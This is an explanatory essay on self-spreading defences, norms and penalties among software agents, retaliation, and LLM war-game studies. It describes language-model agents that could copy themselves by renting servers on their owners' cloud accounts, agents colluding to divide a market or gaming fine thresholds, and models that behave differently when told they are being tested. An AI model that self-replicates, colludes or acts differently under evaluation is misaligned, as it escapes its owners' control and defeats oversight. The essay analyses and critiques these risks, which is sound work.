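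Welchia lacked tolerance, since it broke into vulnerable computers whether or not Blaster had infected them. It also lacked suppression, because each computer it patched went on searching for others. Traffic therefore grew as fewer computers needed treatment. If each treated computer sent a hypothetical 100 messages a second, 10 computers would send 1,000 a second and 10,000 would send a million.

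Its author included one limit: the program would delete itself once the computer's clock reached 2004. An expiry date stops a program from running forever, but this one was months away and did nothing to reduce the traffic in the meantime. A limit on new contacts, like the one in Williamson's throttle, would have reduced the congestion but also slowed the spread of the patch. It still would not have made the break-ins acceptable, because the owners had not agreed to the patch or the restart.

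Unlike the simulated defences, Welchia ran on computers in ordinary use. It shows that a self-spreading defence can still cause harm when its author means well and the patch it installs is real. Other such defences would not necessarily congest networks, since much of the damage came from the way Welchia searched for targets.

### Defenders that go wrong

Similar proposals may return with language-model agents. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some of these agents consist mainly of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, describing their personality and instructions. The rest of the software is free to download, and the language model runs on another company's computers. An agent with access to its owner's cloud account could rent a server, install the software, copy its files across and start a second version of itself.

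Once agents copy themselves, natural selection can act on them. A mutation can be as simple as a line that an agent adds to its own files, and versions that spread better become more common. The essay compares the danger to computer viruses. It describes the danger as less severe than that of a model copying its own weights (the very large files that hold what it has learned), but likely to arrive sooner.

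One possible response is to release defensive agents that spread as the harmful ones do and hunt them down. The risk is that selection would act on the defenders too. Protecting computers takes time and money that a defender could use to copy itself, so a mutant that stopped protecting them would have an advantage. Suppose such a mutant starts as one agent among 1,000 and multiplies 10% faster per generation than the working defenders. Mutants would be as numerous as working defenders after about 73 generations. Leukaemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and immune system, are a version of this problem in the body.

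Defenders on the open internet would also lack the recognition and support that the rest of the body gives immune cells. A hosting company that found an unfamiliar agent on its servers would have reason to remove it, whatever the agent claimed to be doing. Security organisations could digitally sign each defender and give it a unique number and an expiry time so that hosts could recognise it. Hosts could then refuse mutated defenders, provided that the signature covered the agent's files and the hosts checked it regularly.

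A simpler answer is to prevent defenders from copying themselves. An operator can start as many as necessary from one approved copy, replace them regularly, and discard any changes they have made to their own files. A defender that goes wrong then leaves no descendants, so selection cannot favour defenders that spread. The body could not easily do this, because it has no central store of new immune cells ready for each infection. A software operator has such a store and loses little by using it, as long as the operator's own systems keep working during the attack.

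Denying a defender the means to reproduce is a stronger safeguard than instructing it not to. The agent that rented a server needed only its owner's cloud account and ordinary software, so a defender should not have credentials that let it rent servers, create accounts or start other agents. An attacker could still hijack a single defender and misuse its access to the systems it protects.

TNO's lymphocyte needs very little access. It watches one application and can leave a probe unanswered, which prompts Kubernetes to restart the application. If one lymphocyte malfunctions, it can keep its copy of the application offline, but the other three copies can keep running. All four lymphocytes use the same rule, so if it misclassified a new login page as an attack, all four copies might restart at once and take the whole service down. Allowing only one restart at a time would prevent this, but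 in a real attack on all four copies, the last would stay infected for about half a minute while the others restarted.

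## Shared rules and graduated penalties among agents

An operator who owns every agent in a system can slow, isolate or restart any of them. When agents belong to different owners, nobody may have that authority, yet the agents can still harm one another by taking too much of a shared resource, such as radio bandwidth, electricity or computing time. Human communities with the same problem often rely on norms instead.

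A norm for software has to be precise enough for a program to check, such as "take no more than your allocation". Designers can apply it through regimentation, which makes breaking the norm impossible, or through enforcement, which penalises agents that break it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) traces this research to the "social laws" that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995. Regimentation is simpler, but it works only where some component controls the action. A server can refuse requests above a limit, but it can't easily stop two trading agents from dividing a market between them, because each sale looks legitimate by itself.

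Enforcement depends on someone noticing violations. In peer monitoring, agents check one another instead of relying on an outside inspector. They may also keep records of one another's past behaviour, called reputations, and consult them before interacting. The harshest penalty is usually exclusion from the group and its shared resource, which groups with graduated penalties keep as a last resort.

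### Lessons from fisheries, forests and irrigation

Economists call a fishery or a shared pasture a common-pool resource. Each user gets the full benefit of taking more, while everyone shares the damage, so standard theory predicts that self-interested users will exhaust the resource. Many scholars therefore thought that only private ownership or government control could protect such resources.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had managed their own shared resources. In 1990 she published eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Two concern policing. Monitors are users or answer to the users, and rule-breakers face graduated penalties. The other six are clear boundaries, rules that suit local conditions, a say for users in changing the rules, easy ways to settle disputes, freedom from outside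 interference, and several layers of organisation for larger systems.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 individual cases from them. For each principle, they compared the success of communities that followed it with the success of those that didn't:

| Condition | Succeeded with it | Succeeded without it | Correlation with success |
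|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |

Accountable monitors had the strongest association with success of any principle. Graduated penalties had a weaker association, and fewer than half of the cases gave enough information to be included in that comparison.

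Case studies like these show association more readily than cause. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easy both to preserve its forest and to agree on mild penalties. The causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Rules on paper also may not be enforced. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

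Some communities may hardly need penalties. One researcher found that villagers in western Zimbabwe preferred to spend time negotiating agreement over water, and that the most successful village also cooperated in many other ways. Laboratory experiments support part of this and are better evidence of cause, because the experimenter sets the conditions. Ostrom reports in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that isolated, anonymous people overused a shared resource, and that simply letting them talk reduced the overuse.

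### Ostrom's principles as program rules

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, wrote six of the eight principles as formal rules. They left out freedom from outside interference and layered organisation. They used the Event Calculus, a logical language for stating which events change which facts. In simplified form, the rules for penalties work like this:

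1. If a monitor reports that a member took more than its allocation, the member's count of offences rises by one.
2. The head agent may then raise the member's penalty level to match the count.
3. A member whose penalty level is above zero loses the power to request resources.
4. When the level reaches a threshold that the group has set, the gatekeeper agent may exclude the member.
5. A member may appeal. If the head accepts the appeal, the count and the level both fall by one.

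The rules distinguish the power to make a valid request from the physical ability to take resources. An excluded agent loses only the power, so the group also has to watch for outsiders taking resources without asking.

To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues wrote a C++ simulation that followed these rules. It had 100 members, 20 outsiders and a pool of up to 10,000 units that refilled at varying rates. Half the members were willing to take up to 20% more than their allocation, half the outsiders took resources illicitly, and some members took the wrong amount by accident. Monitors checked 10% of the members at each step. Members went without resources for five steps after a first offence, ten after a second and 15 after a third, and further offences led to exclusion. The team ran each set of rules 100 times.

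| Rules in force | What happened | Resources obtained (thousands of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation and voting | Four fifths of groups exhausted the pool before step 140 | 765 |
| The same, plus monitoring and exclusion for a first offence | Very few exhausted it, but far more than 50 members were lost | 1,000 |
| The same, with graduated penalties instead | None exhausted it, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
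| The same, plus appeals | Very few exhausted it, and still more members stayed | 1,581 |

The theoretical maximum was about 2,002. Replacing immediate exclusion with graduated penalties raised the total by 54%. This seems to be mainly because the group no longer expelled members for honest mistakes.

Part of this advantage comes from the design of the simulation. Members could become more compliant after a penalty, but excluded members could never rejoin, so only graduated penalties gave members a chance to reform within the group. If penalties had no effect on later behaviour, the advantage would probably be smaller. The simulation also assumed that monitors never made false reports. It compared graduated penalties only with immediate exclusion, the harshest alternative, so it does not show that graduated penalties are better than a moderate fixed penalty.

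Monitoring could do more harm than the offences. Each check used 50 units, about as much as a member usually requested. When every member was honest, checking 10% of them at each step exhausted the pool in all 100 runs and cut the total from 1,987 thousand units to 405 thousand. When half were dishonest, the same checks raised it from 606 thousand to 1,306 thousand. A designer who doesn't know how honest the members are can't tell in advance whether monitoring will help. This weakens the team's conclusion that the principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting groups, since a fully honest group did best without monitoring its members.

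### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters a self-interested agent if the expected loss is larger than the gain from breaking the rule:

$$p \times S > G$$

An agent expects to lose by breaking a rule when $pS > G$, where $p$ is the probability of detection, $S$ is the penalty and $G$ is the gain. If the gain is 2 and monitors detect half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 4, because at 4 the expected loss (0.5 × 4 = 2) only equals the gain. If they detect one violation in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20. A group can therefore save money on monitoring by raising penalties, but each false accusation then does more damage.

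Suppose one group uses a fixed penalty of 5, and another imposes 1 for a first offence, 5 for a second and 25 for a third. If half of all violations are detected, an agent commits two violations on average for each penalty it receives, and gains 4 from them.

| Agent | Fixed penalty | Graduated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, wrongly accused once | Loses 5 | Loses 1 |
| Honest, wrongly accused three times | Loses 15 | Loses 31 |
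| Breaks the rule until its first penalty, then stops | Loses 1 on average | Gains 3 on average |
| Breaks the rule until its third penalty, then stops | Loses 3 on average | Loses 19 on average |

The graduated penalty for an honest agent's single mistake is a fifth as large. This leniency also lets a dishonest agent profit until its first penalty. After that, the agent has reason to stop, because the expected penalty for the next violation is 2.5 and the gain is still 2.

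Repeated false accusations reverse the comparison, and an honest agent then loses about twice as much under the graduated penalty. This could easily happen over a long period if offences never expire. Under Pitt and colleagues' rules, an agent's offence count falls only after a successful appeal. Letting old offences expire would protect honest agents, but a patient offender could then break the rule once in every expiry period.

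### Language-model agents sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language-model agents could manage a shared resource without formal penalties. Its simulation, GovSim, had five agents, all running on the same model. In one scenario they fished in a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had caught, and could then discuss it. The remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit, so from a full lake the five could safely catch 10 tons each. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it collapsed. The other two scenarios applied the same mathematics to a pasture and a polluted river.

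The team tested 15 models, with five runs in each scenario. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of its runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, while models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B never did. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%, even without penalties. Survival times also improved when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

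Piatti and colleagues then tested how well a norm survives a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, which is only three fewer successes in 15 runs. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large share at first but took less after the others objected. Verbal objections alone were sometimes enough, but the drop in survival gives reason to doubt that a group can rely on them.

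### Agents that could pay to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to punish one another. Seven agents, all running on the same model, played 15 rounds of a public-goods game. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group, so an agent that contributed one token got back only about 0.23, even though the group as a whole gained.

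Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with penalties and rewards and one without. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or give another member one. In a group of seven, an agent that contributed nothing gained about 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed everything. Its contribution was visible, so detection was certain, and if each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18, enough to meet the deterrence condition. But each of the six would do better by leaving the punishment to the others.

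In an earlier experiment with people, which served as the model for this one, participants punished more often than they rewarded. The language models did the opposite:

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with penalties | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
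| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama's agents contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone. The possibility of punishment may have encouraged them, or they may have been inclined to contribute anyway. Because agents chose their own group, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models trained to reason at length cooperated less. o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. But o3-mini at medium reasoning never contributed that little, and it always chose the group with penalties. Most models had five runs, but two of the reasoning models had only one.

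The game also gave every agent a new label each round. Agents could punish a low contribution they had just seen, but they couldn't recognise a repeat offender, so neither reputations nor graduated penalties for individual agents could develop.

### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested graduated penalties directly. They had two language-model agents act as firms that made the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Earlier research had found that such agents often divide the market, with each firm specialising in one product, even though they can't communicate. This reduces competition and tends to raise profits.

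The experiment compared three conditions. In one, the agents simply tried to maximise profit. In another, their prompts also contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output and market shares and applied penalties in stages:

1. A warning, which cost nothing.
2. A fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100% for further violations, with a minimum of $200.
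3. Suspension from the market for a fixed number of rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expired. Firms could also earn credits towards lower fines by competing again.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition. The team rated collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
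|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Graduated penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Graduated penalties reduced collusion by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, a large effect, and collusion fell in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the collusion rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

Under the deterrence condition, if the monitor detected collusion in every round, a 35% fine would make collusion unprofitable unless it raised profits by more than about 54%. If the monitor detected it in half of the rounds, the threshold would fall to about 21%. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended firms only 12 times, so most of the deterrence probably came from fines.

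It is less clear that the graduated steps caused the improvement, because no condition used a fixed penalty for comparison. Agents in the third condition also received a notice every round explaining what the system monitored and how to recover their standing. Some of the improvement could have come from this advice instead of the fines.

The ratings also used the two measures that could trigger fines: how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. Agents might have learned to keep these measures low while restricting competition in another way. Their total profits fell by 16%, which is some evidence against this, but the fines account for part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

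### When agents ignore penalties or change their names

A fine deters an agent only if losing money hinders something the agent is trying to achieve. It did for the simulated firms, which were instructed to maximise profit. An agent told only to finish a task quickly may have no reason to avoid a fine, but its owner might, and could correct or replace it. Suspension limits harm even if neither the agent nor its owner cares, because a suspended agent can't keep taking the resource. No penalty deters an accident, such as a broken sensor that makes a robot draw too much power.

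Graduated penalties also require the group to recognise a repeat offender. With the penalties of 1, 5 and 25, an agent gains 3 on average if it breaks the rule until its first penalty and then stops. If it can return under a new name, it can make this gain repeatedly without ever facing the penalty of 5. Exclusion fails too, because an excluded agent can rejoin under a new name. A fixed penalty of 5 would still deter the agent if the group could collect it before the agent left.

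One remedy is to charge an entry fee for each new name. In this example, a fee above 3 would remove the profit from starting again, but every honest newcomer would also have to pay it. A deposit that the group refunds to members with a clean record would be fairer, as long as false accusations are rare.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a proposal to give agents persistent cryptographic identifiers that nobody can forge. Such an identifier can show that an agent is the same one as yesterday, but not whether its owner has other agents. An owner with ten agents could use up ten first warnings before any of them faced a fine. Recording each agent's offences under its owner's name would prevent this, but someone would have to verify who owns each agent.

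### Policing in insect colonies

Honeybee colonies also police their members, but relatedness makes this much easier to sustain. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers usually eat these eggs and leave the queen's alone.

Kinship helps explain why. A worker and the queen's sons share a mother, so a gene in the worker has a 25% chance of also being in any one of those sons. If the queen has mated with ten males, most workers are half-sisters, and the chance for another worker's son is only about 15%. A worker that removes other workers' eggs therefore helps spread her own genes. If the queen had mated only once, the chance for another worker's son would be 37.5%, and this reason for policing would disappear.

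Worker bees that eat other workers' eggs have a built-in stake in this policing, whereas a software agent that monitors a rival's agents needs some other reward. The communities Ostrom studied supplied one by choosing monitors who used the resource themselves or answered to those who did. The bees' policing also works without deterrence, because eating an egg removes the benefit of laying it even if the worker that laid it never changes her behaviour. A software group could copy this by cancelling a forbidden transaction instead of fining the agent afterwards. Cancelling would work even on an agent that ignores fines or returns under a new name, but it would not help when the harm is irreversible, such as when an agent has published a secret.

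## Limits on retaliation and runaway interaction

Only someone with authority over a forbidden transaction can cancel it. An agent that cannot appeal to such an authority may retaliate on its own, and the two sides may then retaliate against each other with increasing force.

Whether retaliation between two agents escalates depends on the combined strength of their responses. Suppose agent A answers every attack with $a$ times the harm it received, and agent B with $b$ times. Each full exchange then multiplies the harm by $a \times b$. The harm grows if this product is above 1, just as an outbreak grows when its reproduction number is above 1. If both agents return 1.5 times the harm they receive, the product is 2.25, and after five exchanges the harm is nearly 58 times as large. If B returns only 0.6 times the harm, the product is 0.9 and the exchange fades, even though A still overreacts.

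An agent can sometimes end an escalation by limiting its own response. This fails if the other side overreacts enough. If one agent responds at 0.6 times the strength of what it receives and the other responds at twice the strength, the exchange still grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. A platform can stop both agents, however aggressive they are, by blocking all traffic between them for a minute. To do this it must have control over both agents, and the block also interrupts their harmless exchanges.

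### Tit for tat and the cost of mistakes

The best-known rule for limited retaliation is tit for tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. The tournaments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player's points depend on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
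|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players each earn 3 points a round. Against a player who always defects, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so it is hard to exploit. Because it returns exactly what it receives, it is right at the threshold where a quarrel between two such players neither grows nor fades.

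This becomes a problem as soon as someone makes a mistake. Suppose A defects once by accident. B defects in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. Then they swap, and they go on swapping, each getting 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player who was due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was due to cooperate defects, both are stuck with defection and 1 point a round until the next mistake. When both players are equally prone to mistakes, they end up spending a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting:

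$$\tfrac{1}{4}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2.5) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) = 2.25$$

Two players who tossed a coin for every move would do just as well. Making mistakes rarer postpones the decline but doesn't raise this long-run average.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed a remedy in 1992, which they called generous tit for tat. It always answers cooperation with cooperation, but it forgives a defection with some probability $g$. Too much forgiveness would invite exploitation. A player who defects once gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). If that player then returns to cooperation, retaliation comes with probability $1-g$ and costs 3 points (0 instead of 3). Defecting therefore brings no profit as long as

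$$3(1-g) \ge 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A player that forgives one defection in three retaliates against two thirds of the defections it receives, which is below the threshold. An accidental defection then leads to an average of about three defections, including the accident. If players make mistakes in 1% of their moves, two such players average about 2.97 points each per round.

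### Why animals often hold back

Animals that compete for food or territory often settle the contest by display, and the loser leaves unhurt. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price showed that individual advantage can explain this restraint, without assuming that animals act for the good of the species.

In the simplest version of their argument, the hawk–dove model, a hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove only displays, and it retreats if the other animal attacks. If the prize is worth 2 and an injury is worth −10, two hawks that meet each have an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so the average payoff for each is (2 − 10)/2 = −4.

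| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Neither type can take over completely. A lone hawk among doves always gets 2 while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. A lone dove among hawks gets 0 while they get −4, so doves spread. If $p$ is the share of hawks, the two types do equally well when

$$-4p + 2(1-p) = 1-p$$

which gives $p = 0.2$. At that point only 4% of contests are between two hawks (0.2 × 0.2). The same result holds if every animal fights in a fifth of its contests. Everyone averages 0.8, less than the 1 they would get if all were doves, but an all-dove population could not keep hawks out.

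The restraint depends entirely on how harmful an injury is. If an injury reduced the loser's payoff by 1 instead of 10, two hawks would average 0.5 each. Fighting would then be the better choice against either type, and the doves would disappear.

### Striking back at the wrong machine

That last result weakens the case for using the threat of retaliation to deter computer attackers. An attacker who works through stolen or rented machines loses little when a defender destroys one. The loss falls mainly on the machine's owner, who may know nothing about the attack.

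Suppose an intruder takes over a hospital's server and uses it to attack a bank. The bank's defence traces the attack to the server and disables the server. The intruder moves to another machine, and the hospital loses its records system. If the hospital also has an autonomous defence that strikes back, that defence may classify the bank's response as an unprovoked attack, and the two systems begin attacking each other even though the organisations had no dispute.

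In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, retaliation always hits the player who defected. Players can make mistakes, but no outsider can forge a player's move. On a network, however, someone who wants two organisations to fight can attack one from the other's computers. Forgiveness shortens the resulting conflict, but the outsider can start another. Nowak and Sigmund's forgiveness rate of one in three was also calculated for the four payoffs in their game, so programming it into a defence as a general rule would be a mistake.

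The more modest principle that carries over is that a defence should allow for mistaken responses and do less harm than it receives. Responses that act on the defender's own systems are safer still. If an attack reaches a bank through a hospital's server, the bank can close the connection without knowing who is behind the attack. This may inconvenience the hospital, but it leaves the records system running.

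### Restraint in NATO's design for a defence agent

A NATO research group worked from 2016 to 2020 on autonomous cyber defence for military vehicles and other machines whose communications an enemy might jam, leaving remote specialists unable to help. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018) sets out the thinking of the group, which Kott chaired. It describes an agent that runs on a computer, watches for hostile software, and destroys or weakens what it finds.

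The design allows the agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where it resides and only under rules of engagement. The agent may copy or move itself to another computer only under exceptional, well-specified conditions, and only within a friendly network. Kott argues that these conditions distinguish it from "good viruses" such as the Welchia worm.

The first limit prevents much of the harm from misidentifying attackers. An agent that can destroy things only on the network it defends can't wreck an outside hospital's server, even if it misidentifies the source of an attack. This matters because Kott expects future battlefields to include cities with perhaps a million connected devices per square kilometre, many of them owned by civilians.

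Kott concedes that the agent may still "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or delete important data. He says this risk has to be weighed against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

The design lets a controller observe, direct and modify everything the agent does, but Kott admitted that such control would often be impossible. Five years later, in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) argued that a person should usually not intervene while the agent is fighting, even when the connection works. He compared the person to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out. The passenger is out of practice and probably slower than the car, and human reflexes are even less suited to computer attacks than to driving.

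Kott would have people control the agent earlier and more slowly. They choose its goals, training examples and tests, and can change its goals and constraints while it runs. In exceptional cases, the agent may contact a controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself.

The comparison with driving is persuasive for actions that take a fraction of a second, but weaker for decisions that could sometimes wait for an answer, such as whether to wipe a vehicle's navigation software. The 2018 paper allowed for a person to decide on a specific destructive action, and that seems worth keeping wherever a delay is acceptable. Supervision can also conflict with secrecy, because the agent has to hide from hostile software and reporting to a controller can reveal it.

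The case for these limits rests on argument alone. Kott mentions a prototype that responded to an attack with a defensive action, but this did not test whether the limits hold when the agent is wrong.

### The first war games with language models

Researchers have tested escalation mostly in simulated crises between countries, with language models making the decisions. The usual design comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. The team tested five models in three opening situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination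 ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

They gave each action a score according to its severity:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Ordinary business | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

A country's escalation score for a turn is the sum of the weights assigned to its actions. The weights are a matter of judgement, and one nuclear strike counts as much as 15 acts of posturing.

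No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns, and all of them built up their armed forces. GPT-3.5 escalated most in the neutral situation, where its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156% (the paper incorrectly gives 256%). GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in roughly one action in 500 to 800, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions. Most of the differences between the first and last scores were not statistically significant, and all five models are now outdated.

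A partial replication suggests that some of this escalation was easy to reduce. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran the neutral scenario ten times per setting with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one model are limited support for that conclusion, especially as scores still rose during the game and nobody measured whether the countries achieved their other aims.

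### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, first announcing an intention and then choosing an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave the options numerical values that the models did not see: 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic attack and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

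| Model | Reached tactical use | Reached strategic threat | Reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting self-play games twice, so GPT-5.2's 14% is two cases. GPT-5.2 does not seem to have decided to start an all-out war in either. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible was told. According to Payne's main text, GPT-5.2 had chosen options valued at 950 and 725 before accidents raised both to 1,000, although he describes the final actions as choices in some footnotes. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once.

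Threats rarely led the opponent to de-escalate. It did so after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18% of the time after tactical use. Eight options involved some concession, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model ever chose one.

The rules of Payne's game discouraged the concessions whose absence he finds alarming. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory at once, and it could see the results of earlier turns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where tit for tat is known to succeed, two restrained players both do well. In Payne's game one side's gain was always the other's loss, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether the models would accept a compromise that benefited both.

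GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of six without. The scenarios also differed, so the deadlines may not fully explain the gap. Still, a safety test without a deadline would have understated how often the model reached nuclear use.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use when models answered single questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered prompts built from 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of responses, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

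Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. With a 2% chance per turn, only about 27% of games that long would include nuclear use. The much higher rates in his table probably result partly from the rules and from the way each move built on the last. Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, so a single run of a crisis is weak evidence of what a model will usually do.

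A third experiment, in Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), comes closest to the prisoner's dilemma. Chupilkin told agents to choose between attacking and doing nothing, with the outcomes ranked in the same order as the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He ran 320 games with four models, 80 under each condition.

| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
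| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents, known end after ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who could exchange public messages | 42.5% |

A known end undermines cooperation because nobody can retaliate after the last round. Both sides therefore expect an attack in that round, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Non-binding messages still helped, as they did in Ostrom's experiments with people and in the simulated fishery. Because the game stopped at the first attack, it tests only whether agents strike first, not whether they would retaliate, escalate or forgive.

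### What a simulated crisis cannot show

A model may behave differently because it is in a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. Their apparent priorities also changed. The probability of success had the largest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 models with it. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive, but his result means that neither average can be used to predict what a model would do in a real crisis.

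In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several language models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in that study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion.

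The simulations also do not show whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) did compare models with people, and the match was closest in the first round and declined afterwards for nearly all models. The models are therefore the poorest guide to human behaviour in the later rounds, when escalation develops.

Comparisons within one experiment are more useful than its absolute rates, because a figure such as "86% of games" mostly describes one model under one set of rules. If the same model attacks less often when it can send messages, that is a reason to test communication in a real system.

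### Halting a whole market

Trading programs already in use react to one another's orders within fractions of a second, and exchanges can stop them all at once.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the program limited its activity by aiming to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. But it took no account of price, and the panic itself affected volume. As fast trading firms passed contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, those firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

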